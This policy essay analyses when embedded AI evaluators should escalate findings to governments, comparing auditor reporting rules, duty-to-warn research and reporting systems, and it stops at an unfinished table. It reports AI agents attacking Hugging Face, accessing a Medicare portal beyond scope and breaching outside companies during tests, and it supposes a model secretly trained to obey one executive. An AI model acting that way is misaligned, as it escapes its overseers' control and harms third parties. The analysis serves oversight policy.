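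The proposal has gaps of its own, most of which Ortega acknowledges. It sets no standard of evidence for when an event "weakens" a claim, and a single new jailbreak could arguably weaken several. Developers would have reason to make as few claims as possible, so an agency might have to review the cases before release. The proposal leaves open how actively developers must look for incidents and whether the rules apply to models with published weights. It covers only models already in public use, so it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test.

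An evaluator could treat a finding as much more serious if it contradicts something the developer has told a government or the public in writing, such as a claim that its agents cannot reach the internet during tests. Two reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a statement is false than on whether a disaster is coming.

Charnock and colleagues address escalation by evaluators themselves most directly. They suggest that an evaluator might go to a government in particularly serious cases, "such as potential legal violations or imminent threats to safety", after other routes have failed. The assessment agreement could name the recipient and define the threshold in advance. But they say they do not examine which criteria should trigger escalation. "Potential legal violations" could include a tax offence but exclude the Hugging Face attack. "Imminent threats to safety" could mean that harm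 is imminent or that the last chance to prevent it is, and a developer's lawyer would presumably argue for the first, narrower meaning.

### How many alarms would be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when real catastrophes are rare. Suppose one in 200 of an evaluator's worrying findings is a true warning, meaning that a catastrophe would follow if nobody outside the developer acted. Suppose also that the evaluator's test flags 90% of the true warnings and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

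Out of 20,000 such findings, 100 would be true warnings, and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 5% of the other 19,900, which is 995. So 1,085 findings would carry a flag, and only 90 of those, about 8%, would be true. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

(0.90 × 0.005) ÷ (0.90 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 0.083

The government would receive about 11 false alarms for every true warning. Nobody knows how rare true warnings actually are, but if they were ten times rarer than this assumes, at one in 2,000, fewer than 1% of flagged findings would be true.

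If the evaluator applied a second, equally accurate test to the flagged findings, the share of true warnings among those that failed both would rise sharply, to about 62%, but the two tests together would catch only 81% of true warnings. This assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes. Two reviewers who read the same misleading log will probably both be misled, so the second test should use different evidence, such as the network's own records of what an agent did.

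An 8% chance of catastrophe would justify a confidential telephone call, but rarely the seizure of a company's servers. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that their coordinating office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At the rates in the example, the test would flag about 54 of 1,000 reports a year, roughly one a week, and four or five of those would be true. An office of that size could look into each one, provided that flags led first to an inquiry and not directly to emergency measures.

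### Why not escalate everything

When the possible loss is very large, the arithmetic seems to favour telling the government about every finding. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a true warning would prevent a tenth of that loss on average, or $100 billion. If each warning, true or false, costs $50 million in delays and investigations, the evaluator should warn the government whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 2,000.

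In the earlier example, the test missed 10 true warnings among the 18,915 findings it did not flag, or about 1 in 1,900. By this reasoning, the evaluator should report even the findings its test did not flag, which would make the test pointless.

The calculation assumes that each warning is equally valuable however many the government receives. In the example, reporting everything would give officials 18 times as many cases to examine but only a ninth more true ones. They would spend less time on each and might stop taking the evaluator seriously. O'Brien and colleagues feared that unclear definitions would cause a similar problem, because developers might report too much to avoid liability and overwhelm the office that reads the reports. They cited the difficulties of CyberTipline, an American system for reporting child sexual abuse material.

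It also assumes that developers will keep showing the evaluator as much as before. An evaluator that escalates only flagged findings passes on 90% of the true warnings it sees, while one that escalates everything passes on all of them but may see fewer. If escalating everything leads developers to hide more than a tenth of the real dangers, the government will hear about fewer of them than if the evaluator escalated only flagged findings. This holds whether a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion or a thousand times as much, because both rules fail by missing the same kind of catastrophe. False alarms further weaken the case for escalating everything.

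Very small probabilities are also too uncertain to support a decision. Nobody assessing a new kind of danger can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 200,000, yet under the calculation only the first would justify a call. A minimum such as 5% is crude, but people can apply it. In the example, the average flagged finding would meet this minimum, but the average cleared one would not.

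An evaluator with strong evidence that a single event could kill a large part of humanity should warn the government, even if that means losing every later report, because those reports are useful only if people survive to act on them. The case against escalating every finding applies to doubtful ones, and no developer should be able to use it to hold back a well-supported warning.

### Four hard cases

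An evaluator might find that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon when its safeguards are off, but refuses when they are on. This meets the severity test, but the chance of disaster stays low while the safeguards hold. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, there will also be later chances to restrict it, so the evaluator should not raise an alarm. The evaluator should raise one if the developer is about to publish the weights and will not delay or add precautions, because users could then remove the safeguards. The evaluator should also attack the safeguards itself before relying on them, since METR found previously unknown gaps in Anthropic's monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues would want the government to know about such a capability even if the safeguards worked, so that defenders have time to prepare. An ordinary report can give the government this information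 within weeks.

The theft of a sufficiently dangerous model's weights is the clearest case for escalation. While the only stolen copy is on one server, somebody may be able to seize it or shut it down, but a day later there could be hundreds of copies. The developer may do everything it can and still fail, because it cannot search premises or ask a foreign police force for help. The evaluator should therefore tell the government however well the developer is responding. If the stolen model is no more capable than those anyone can already download, the theft is not a catastrophe and should be left to the police.

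An agent acting outside its authorised scope may meet the trigger, depending on whether the developer can stop it. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal probably did not threaten mass harm, so a catastrophe trigger would not have applied, and a separate rule on unauthorised access would have to cover it. The Hugging Face attack came closer to meeting the trigger, because agents with strong hacking skills were out of control on another company's systems. While such agents remain out of control, the evaluator should assess what they could do next as well as what they have done. It may have trouble finding a government agency to report to. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues observed that no existing US agency was clearly responsible for autonomous or deceptive models.

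The hardest case is a suspected plan to seize power with AI. An evaluator might discover that a model the armed forces are about to adopt has been secretly trained to obey one executive over its lawful users. A severity test based only on deaths and property damage would miss this, so the table includes the overthrow of constitutional government. Kolt and colleagues include signs of power-seeking among the dangerous capabilities that developers should report, but they mean power-seeking by an AI system, and in this case a person is seeking power.

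Waiting until harm is imminent would be a mistake, because the last peaceful chance to stop such a plan may pass when the armed forces install the model, months before anybody uses it. But false alarms would also be common, because an executive's boast about controlling the future, or a model that defers oddly to its maker, could easily have an innocent explanation. The evaluator should therefore have technical evidence, such as a hidden instruction that outsiders can reproduce, before it makes an accusation.

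The test of the developer's response also works differently here, because the people who would normally respond may be the plotters. Warning them first would give them time to destroy the evidence. Officials might be involved too, so if a contract names only one agency, the warning could go to a conspirator. The contract should name at least two recipients who do not answer to the same person, such as a federal inspector general and the senior members of both parties on a congressional committee.

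## Escalation in steps: management, board, government

A trigger determines when an evaluator should warn a government, but the evaluator must also decide whom to tell first. Under most proposals, it would first tell the people who can fix the problem, then whoever supervises them, and the government only if neither acts. INPO's rule for utilities that fail to report their own violations follows a similar order. American securities law has a more complete version, with legal force and deadlines.

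### How Section 10A works

Companies listed on American exchanges must hire an outside firm to audit their accounts. The auditor sees contracts, bank records and internal correspondence, and professional rules require it to keep them confidential. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act makes an exception for illegal acts that the company fails to correct. Congress added the section in 1995, partly to expose fraud before it caused losses and lawsuits, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Adopts New Audit Requirements* (1997).

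Under the U.S. Code's *Audit requirements*, every such audit must include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the accounts. An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act follows four steps.

1. **Management.** The auditor works out whether somebody has probably broken the law and what the consequences might cost the company. It tells the appropriate managers as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential. Compliance Week points out that the auditor's first duties apply whether or not the act is material to the accounts.
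2. **The board.** The auditor reports formally to the full board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts and that neither senior management nor the board has put it right in time. The failure must also be serious enough that the auditor expects to resign or to depart from its standard report, according to the U.S. Code's *15 USC 78j1*.
3. **The company tells the regulator.** The company has one business day from the board's receipt of the report to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. It must also give the auditor a copy of the notice.
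4. **The auditor tells the regulator.** If the company misses that deadline, the auditor has until the end of the next business day to resign or to send the SEC its report, as SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) explains. Resigning does not let the auditor keep quiet, because another paragraph of the statute requires an auditor that resigns to send the report anyway.

Suppose an auditor discovers that managers of a mining company bribed an official to obtain a licence worth a large share of the company's revenue. The managers refuse to investigate, and the audit committee supports them. The auditor delivers its formal report to the board on a Monday. The company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday. If the auditor has not received a copy of that notice by then, it must send its own report by the end of Wednesday.

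The auditor must act if it doesn't receive a copy of the notice, so it doesn't have to investigate whether the company has told the SEC or argue about whether a vague phone call was enough. An AI evaluator's contract could easily include the same rule. It would require the developer to send the evaluator a copy of any notice it gives to an agency, and would treat a missing copy as a failure to notify.

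Only the last two steps in Section 10A have fixed deadlines. An auditor may spend months deciding whether an act was illegal, whether it was material and whether the company's response was "timely and appropriate". That delay is tolerable for a bribe paid last year, but much less so for a model whose weights the developer will publish within days. Section 10A also covers only illegal acts, so an AI rule that copied it exactly would not cover a dangerous capability that broke no law.

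### How often auditors reach the last step

Reports to the SEC under Section 10A are rare. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities*, a summary of a recent SEC notice, the agency puts the total reporting burden at five hours a year. If each notice took an hour to prepare, thousands of listed companies would together submit about five a year. The SEC has also seldom punished auditors under the section. FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms*, written after a series of financial scandals, called it a "rarely invoked, but powerful" tool.

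The low number has two plausible explanations. A board that knows its auditor must go to the SEC within days has a strong reason to fix the problem first, so the last step may work mainly as a threat. But an auditor is paid by its client, which gives it a reason to decide that an act was immaterial or that a weak response was adequate, because either conclusion stops the process before the board receives a formal report. To tell which matters more, researchers would need to examine frauds that surfaced later and find out what the auditors knew at the time.

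An escalation rule for AI evaluators would probably produce few reports too, and a government shouldn't take that as proof that developers were fixing everything. The government could ask evaluators to disclose each year, without naming developers, how many findings reached each step. If many findings reached the board and none went further, an official could ask why.

### British bank auditors after BCCI

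British law takes a more direct route for banks. In July 1991 regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had concealed enormous losses through fraud. The Banking Act 1987 already allowed auditors to pass information to the Bank of England, then the banking supervisor, without breaching their duty of confidence to the client, but it did not require them to. In 1992 Lord Justice Bingham's official inquiry into BCCI recommended turning this permission into a duty, and regulations did so in 1994.

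The current duty comes from rules made under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. An auditor must tell the regulator if it reasonably believes that a bank may have broken a regulatory requirement in a way that could be material to the regulator's decisions. The auditor must also report if it believes that the bank may no longer meet the conditions of its licence, or doubts that the bank can stay in business.

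A British auditor does not have to wait until the board fails to act before reporting a matter to the regulator. It will normally discuss the matter with the directors, but British auditing standards require it to go to the regulator without warning the directors if the matter casts doubt on their integrity or competence. The duty can also apply when no law has been broken, since a bank can run out of money legally.

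Both features would suit AI better than the American sequence, because a developer's safeguards may be failing even though it has broken no law, and its leaders may be the people the evaluator suspects. But a British auditor reports to an agency that already supervises the bank, knows its business and can act the same day. A direct duty on AI evaluators would work much less well if the official receiving the report had never heard of the model.

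### Four routes for embedded evaluators

The GovAI paper by Charnock and colleagues describes four arrangements that a developer and an embedded evaluator could agree on. The simplest has no formal procedure. The evaluator gives its findings to the developer, which handles them through its ordinary processes. This makes it easier for developers to volunteer, since they promise nothing about how they will handle the findings, but an important finding may never reach anyone senior. METR's pilot at Anthropic apparently worked this way. Anthropic fixed some serious faults quickly, but METR's public report describes no procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused.

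A second arrangement requires the evaluator to report to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must review the findings and oversee the response. This adds little bureaucracy and stops the team under evaluation from hiding bad results. But that employee may also want to play down an awkward finding, or may lack the authority to make the company's leaders accept an expensive fix.

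The evaluator could also take serious or unresolved concerns to a body that oversees management. Charnock and colleagues mention company boards, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose some of Anthropic's directors. Such a body can overrule a reluctant executive if it has the power to compel action and is independent enough to use it.

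Finally, the evaluator could write a tailored and largely unredacted report for a government agency, which may have the power to investigate and to order repairs even when the developer disputes the findings. But the developer would face greater legal and reputational risks, and might decide not to host evaluators at all.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers set up escalation routes to a senior employee and the board now. They want a route to government added later, for concerns that are particularly serious or remain unresolved internally. Their reason is mostly practical, since a developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can refuse terms it dislikes.

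This is a sensible order for building the practice, but it postpones the one step that helps when a company's leaders understand a danger and have decided to accept it. Evaluators may also have more bargaining power than the recommendation assumes, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to host them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October 2026. By 8 October Anthropic's position in some talks had apparently softened. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. A company that makes concessions on publication might also accept a narrow clause on reporting to government, with one named agency and a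 short list of triggers.

### What METR, Redwood Research and Apollo agreed to

The terms of actual assessments have mostly concerned what evaluators may publish. METR described its own terms in two 2026 publications, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* covers a newer arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the terms that Apollo Research, another evaluator, accepted in November 2026.

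| Assessment | People and time | What the developer could keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Sensitive details |
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | A month-long assessment window | Any non-public information about itself |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Three people for six days | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |
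| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people with roughly the access of internal risk staff | Narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly question each redaction |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |

METR's exercise at Anthropic in March was separate from the four-company pilot, although the pilot's report drew on its findings. None of the four companies could veto that report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could have left the pilot without public notice. A company could therefore have withdrawn when METR found something alarming, and neither the public nor the government would have known to ask about it.

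In the OpenAI case, METR and Redwood agreed on 29 July to answer seven questions about the Hugging Face attack, mainly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, which ended on 13 July. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans for repairs. METR took no payment, but it used free credits for OpenAI's models that it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they pointed out gaps in the data, which considerably improved the report.

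A restricted scope is reasonable for a published investigation, but it should not limit what the evaluator can escalate. An evaluator hired to explain an early July attack might discover that agents still controlled part of the company's network in August. The contract should let it escalate any danger it finds, even one it was not hired to study.

METR opened the OpenAI report by stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement can also serve as a warning. If an evaluator had to write that a redaction did affect its conclusions, an official could ask the developer what was missing, and the evaluator would not have disclosed any secret. This would be slow and depend on somebody noticing, so it could not replace a direct call.

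### When a test harms an outside company

In 2026, several developers' models broke into other companies' systems during security tests, some of which involved Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks. Anthropic disclosed three such breaches on 30 July, in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In August the press reported that one of Meta's models had compromised another company. Charnock and colleagues attribute both developers' breaches to misconfigured test environments that gave the models internet access.

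The interval between April and July does not show that anyone withheld a warning, because the incidents Anthropic reported went undetected at first. Charnock and colleagues do not say when Irregular learned of any breach, or whether an evaluator or a developer first contacted the affected companies, so their account gives no grounds for accusing Irregular of failing to notify anyone. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents. It may be able to establish the order of events.

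If a model breaches an outside company during a security test, that company should not have to wait while the evaluator reports to the developer's managers and board, because it needs to change its passwords and check its systems that day. The contract for the test should therefore name the person who will contact any breached company and set a deadline in hours. An evaluator that built a faulty test environment may be partly to blame, so it could have reasons to delay. The contract can address this by making both the evaluator and the developer responsible for contacting the company until one sends the other proof of having done so.

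### Delay in an emergency

Each internal step uses time that the government might need. Suppose a developer will publish a dangerous model's weights in 96 hours, and the responsible agency needs 48 hours to obtain an order stopping publication. The contract gives the safety officer 24 hours to respond and the board another 48. If the evaluator waits out both periods before telling the agency, the order will come after 24 + 48 + 48 = 120 hours, a day after the weights are published.

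The evaluator should therefore skip the remaining steps whenever completing them would leave the government less time than it needs. In this example, the government must be told within 48 hours and the steps take 72, so the evaluator should call the agency at once and tell the developer at the same time. Charnock and colleagues treat the government as a backstop for cases where internal routes have failed, and they do not obviously provide for emergencies that leave no time to try those routes.

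An evaluator might be tempted to use such a bypass whenever it lost patience with a developer. To guard against this, the contract could require the evaluator to get a second senior staff member's agreement and to send the developer's board a written explanation within a few days. For less urgent findings, each step should still have a deadline in hours or days, because Section 10A's "as soon as practicable" makes it too easy for a developer to delay by asking for another meeting.

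### A board that is part of the problem

Reporting a problem to the board helps if the directors want to stop it, but they may have approved it. A board that voted to release a model despite internal warnings will not learn much from hearing them again, and it may use the delay to prepare its defence.

Section 10A partly deals with this, because the board cannot stop the auditor from reporting to the SEC. It can only make sure the company reports first. But directors involved in a fraud still get advance notice. The British approach is better, and an AI contract could copy it by letting the evaluator skip any person or body that the evidence implicates. To keep this exception narrow, the evaluator should need specific evidence, such as minutes showing that the directors knew of a hidden fault, rather than just a suspicion that they care too much about profit.

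The evaluator also needs to gather such evidence without the developer watching. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company staff observe embedded teams. This might protect trade secrets, but employees would be less likely to confide in an evaluator with a colleague in the room, and managers would learn what the evaluator suspected. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

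### Contracts that forbid disclosure

A contract with a developer may forbid an evaluator from warning a government. Reuters saw one that can bar evaluators from putting confidential information in their reports without the developer's consent. The exact wording of such a clause determines whether it would also prevent a private warning to an agency.

Better publication rights don't automatically solve this. Under its October agreement, METR can publicly question a redaction but must not reveal the withheld information, which a government may need in an emergency. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. That rule is fair for a public report, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip.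 But if it applied to emergency warnings, the evaluator would have to ask the company's permission to pass on an engineer's warning.

The assessment agreement should therefore set separate rules for publication and escalation. The developer could keep fairly broad rights to redact the public report, while a confidentiality exception would let the evaluator send a named agency whatever the agency needs to understand the danger. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the agreement also specify what the evaluator must still redact from such a warning and preserve any legal whistleblowing rights evaluators have.

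Anthropic withholds customer data, model architecture and legally privileged material from METR. The privileged material could include the company's legal advice on whether it must report an incident. An evaluator with a duty to report whatever the developer should have reported would need its own legal advice.

Developers also worry that a private report will not stay private. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its security consultant's report on a data breach. An evaluator can promise to tell the developer about any such demand where the law allows and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential, but the court may refuse.

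### Dependence on the developer for access

An evaluator that angers a developer may not be invited back. METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of its pilot, including the silent exit and the fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. In the OpenAI investigation, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports.

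These admissions concern wording and redactions, and nothing suggests that METR has kept an urgent danger from a government. But the pressure would be much greater if an evaluator had to choose between keeping quiet and reporting its host to the authorities. A reader of METR's pilot report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Financial ties can make this worse. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two firms have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Charnock and colleagues would also rule out payments that depend on the findings. They suggest rotating evaluators between assessments and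 making them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed or one of its rivals. With rotation, however, each new team must learn the company's systems from the beginning.

A contractual duty to escalate would ease this pressure, but a developer could switch to an evaluator whose contract had no such duty. Section 10A avoids this problem because it binds every auditor of a listed company, and a company cannot stay listed without an audit. Listed companies must also announce when they dismiss an auditor or one resigns. Developers could accept a similar rule now by agreeing to announce the end of any embedded assessment and to let the evaluator say whether it disagrees with the stated reason.

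Legislation could go further by giving investigators a legal right of access, so that they would have no reason to fear losing a developer's invitation. A LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted developers to give a neutral body the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, and thought the law might have to require this for incidents above a set severity.

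### Mistaken reports and individual evaluators

An evaluator may warn a government in good faith and turn out to be wrong. The developer might then lose a product launch or a large contract, and sue for damages that a non-profit evaluator could not pay. Section 10A bars private lawsuits against auditors over anything they conclude in the reports it requires them to send to the SEC. Under British law, a bank's auditor similarly breaches no duty by telling the regulator something relevant in good faith.

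AI evaluators have no comparable statute, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a contractual safe harbour. The developer would promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope, including reports made through the agreed process. Software companies already make similar promises to outsiders who look for security flaws, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA recommends this. The evaluator would lose this protection if it ignored the agreed methods or went outside its authorised scope.

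But a contract binds only those who sign it. If an evaluator wrongly told an agency that a cloud company was hosting stolen weights, the cloud company could still sue. Only a legislature could prevent such a lawsuit, and it should probably adopt the British condition of good faith, so that an evaluator that invented a danger to hurt a developer would remain liable.

The person who finds a danger may also disagree with their own employer about whether to report it. Suppose a junior evaluator finds evidence that an agent is running on servers the developer cannot reach, but the director of the evaluation organisation, who is negotiating next year's access, decides the evidence is too weak to escalate. Charnock and colleagues want individual evaluators to be able to take reasonable concerns about serious risks or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own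 organisation. They acknowledge that it is hard to define which events this protection should cover, and that the protection could expose developers to more liability.

The assessment agreement can bar the developer from demanding the evaluator's removal, and the evaluation organisation can promise not to dismiss staff for making such a report. Neither promise would stop employers from quietly refusing to hire the evaluator later, which is a serious threat in a field with so few of them. Extending California's protection for developers' safety staff to outside evaluators would at least give evaluators a legal claim against a developer that retaliated.

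## Whether escalation rules silence sources

Even an evaluator with full legal protection will have nothing to escalate if developers stop confiding in it. The argument for near-absolute confidentiality holds that exceptions will eventually have this effect. It has four premises:

1. Sources fear that what they tell a custodian will reach the authorities.
2. An exception to confidentiality increases that fear.
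3. Frightened sources report less, or leave out the worst details.
4. The lost reports would have prevented more harm than the exception does.

All four must hold. A government could accept that developers are afraid and still want an exception if the fear had little effect on what they disclosed, or if nobody would have acted on the reports they withheld.

There is good evidence that sources are afraid. Doctors and AI developers both say so, and Wei and Heim note that reporting systems rarely try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people who expect a fine are unlikely to volunteer a report. But their fear doesn't show that one more narrow exception to confidentiality makes much difference. A developer already has to worry about subpoenas, leaks and whistleblowers, so it may hardly notice a clause about stolen weights. Or it may see the clause as the one risk it can easily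 avoid, by keeping the evaluator out.

### Aviation and hospital reports

NASA's aviation reporting system shows that people will report in large numbers to a body that makes fixed exceptions to confidentiality for accidents and crimes. The system has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976. It averaged 11,000 a month in 2025, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025).

The totals don't show that the exclusions deter nobody, because nobody knows how many reports NASA would receive without them. The totals wouldn't reveal a mechanic's decision not to describe a possible crime. Most of the reports also don't reflect an individual's decision to trust NASA. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about its reporting forms, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year. Airlines would forward 107,100 of these, or 85%, from forms they had designed themselves, and only about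 18,900 would come directly from individuals.

Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. When reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's programme fell in 2025, the foundation suggested that flying might have become safer, that the drop might be seasonal, or that employees might have stopped taking part. A custodian that received fewer reports after adopting an escalation rule would face the same uncertainty.

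NASA says that removing reporters' protection from penalties would cause a significant loss of safety data. This is plausible, although NASA runs the system and was asking for permission to continue it. NASA's claim is also about the protections as a whole, so it can't be used to judge how much the two exclusions deter people from reporting.

Under a 2005 federal law, American hospitals can send their analyses of medical errors in confidence to private bodies called Patient Safety Organizations. The law keeps this material out of most lawsuits. The exceptions are narrow. A criminal court, for example, may obtain the material only after a judge has examined it privately and found that it contains important evidence of a crime and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Hospitals must still make any reports that other laws require.

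This arrangement resembles what an AI evaluator might want, but it provides little evidence about the chilling effect. Congress introduced the confidentiality and the exceptions together and nationwide, so researchers cannot compare hospitals that have the exceptions with similar hospitals that don't. The exceptions also mostly allow disclosure rather than oblige the organisation to warn anybody.

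### Therapists who must warn

Better evidence comes from psychotherapy, because American states adopted different rules at different times. In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told a psychologist that he wanted to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had him detained, but a supervisor released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

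Many other states then imposed a duty to warn. Some only permitted therapists to warn, and a few had no rule at all. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used these differences to estimate that a duty to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. If this is right, laws meant to save potential victims caused more deaths than they prevented.

An earlier version, Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, sets out the method. It uses death certificates from 1981 to 2003 and a model of roughly this form:

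log(homicide rate) = α × duty + β × permission + controls + state effect + year effect + error

"Duty" equals 1 in a state and year with a mandatory law and 0 otherwise, and "permission" works the same way for laws that allow a warning but don't require one. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana and Vermont. The year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. The controls include unemployment, police spending, suicide rates and each state's own trend. α is the estimated change in a state's homicide rate after it adopted a duty, compared with what the model would otherwise predict. It was about 0.05, or 5%.

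Several checks support the result. The estimated effect was about seven percentage points larger for killings by people the victim knew, which makes sense because the duty generally requires an identifiable victim. Duties created by courts and by legislatures had similar effects, although legislatures are more likely to respond to rising crime. The laws were not associated with changes in manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery, which they should not have affected. Homicides also did not start to rise before the laws passed.

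The study still leaves room for doubt because it measures killings, not what patients told their therapists. For evidence of what patients disclosed, Edwards relies on surveys of therapists. In a 1978 survey, 25% reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In a 1993 survey, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards acknowledges that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because the duty exposed them to lawsuits.

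The size of the effect is also surprising. Edwards cites a British estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the same were true in America, killings by patients would have to rise by half to increase all homicides by 5%. Edwards replies that the relevant group is larger because it includes people whom the law deterred from seeking treatment. That is possible, but nobody counted how many such people there were.

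Another problem is that many states adopted their laws between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up killings in some cities much more than in others. Edwards controlled for this with drug-related deaths in earlier years and federal cocaine arrests in later ones, but concedes that good measures of crack use are scarce. California contributes nothing to the main estimate because it had the duty throughout the period.

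Even if the 5% figure is correct, patients' silence may not be the main cause. A therapist who fears being sued for failing to warn may turn away dangerous patients or avoid asking about violence. Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018), in *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, found signs that making psychiatrists more liable for patients' suicides may also do harm, although those cases do not depend on a duty to warn. An AI escalation rule that exposed evaluators to large damages for missing a danger could similarly lead them to avoid the riskiest developers.

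In the study, states that allowed but did not require therapists to warn showed no clear increase in homicides. The estimates were too imprecise to show that permissions are harmless, but they don't support the idea that a strict duty to warn frightens sources less than letting therapists decide.

The study is therefore the best available evidence that a duty to disclose can do more harm than good, and anyone proposing such a duty for AI should consider it carefully. But it is far from proving that all such duties do more harm than good.

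### How large a fall in reporting a rule can survive

Whether the lost reports matter more than the added warnings is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose that, without an escalation rule, developers would reveal 100 grave matters to a custodian over some long period, and the government would act in time on 30 of them. With the rule, it acts on 80% of the grave matters that the custodian hears about. If the rule reduces reporting of such matters by a share d, the government acts on 80 × (1 − d) of them. The rule still helps as long as

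80 × (1 − d) > 30, which means d < 1 − 30/80 = 62.5%.

So reporting of grave matters could fall by more than half, and the government would still prevent more harm than before. The percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Government acts without the rule | Government acts with the rule | Fall in reporting at which the rule stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 87.5% |
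| 30% | 80% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 40% | 25% |
| 70% | 80% | 12.5% |

A rule is therefore most valuable where serious findings currently lead to no action. A custodian whose private advice already gets most faults fixed belongs near the bottom of the table, and the rule's benefit could be cancelled if even a modest number of sources stopped reporting. A rule also achieves little if the agency receiving the warnings is slow or doesn't understand them.

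The calculation assumes that the government never acts on a matter that the developer hides from the custodian, but an employee or a victim might tell the government about it. If the government acted on 10% of hidden matters, the rule would help unless reporting to the custodian fell by about 71% or more. If the custodian had contributed nothing to the original 30%, developers' silence could not make the government act on a smaller share of matters than before.

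Other considerations favour confidentiality. A developer is most likely to hide problems that are its own fault and that it does not intend to act on, and these are the problems where government is most needed. An escalation rule that halved the number of reports could therefore reduce their total value by much more than half.

The 62.5% figure also leaves out ordinary safety lessons, such as a new jailbreak or a flaw in a testing environment, which other developers can use to protect themselves. Suppose these lessons are worth as much in total as government action on 40 grave matters, and the rule reduces all reporting by the same fraction, d. The total value is 30 + 40 = 70 without the rule and (80 + 40) × (1 − d) with it, so the rule stops helping when reporting falls by about 42%. If the ordinary lessons are worth as much as action on 200 grave matters, the limit is only about 18%.

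A rule that affected only grave matters would avoid this loss, and the limit would return to 62.5%. This is a good reason to write a narrow rule that clearly excludes routine exchanges about jailbreaks. But a source may not trust the boundary, particularly if it cannot tell at first whether a small anomaly will prove grave.

### Reports nobody acted on near Reagan National Airport

Reports prevent harm only if somebody uses them. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The helicopter was on an official route that passed as little as 75 feet below the approach to one of the runways.

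There had been many warnings before the DCA midair collision. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) gave a congressional committee the report's analysis, which describes what the various organisations knew.

| Data | What they showed near the airport | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
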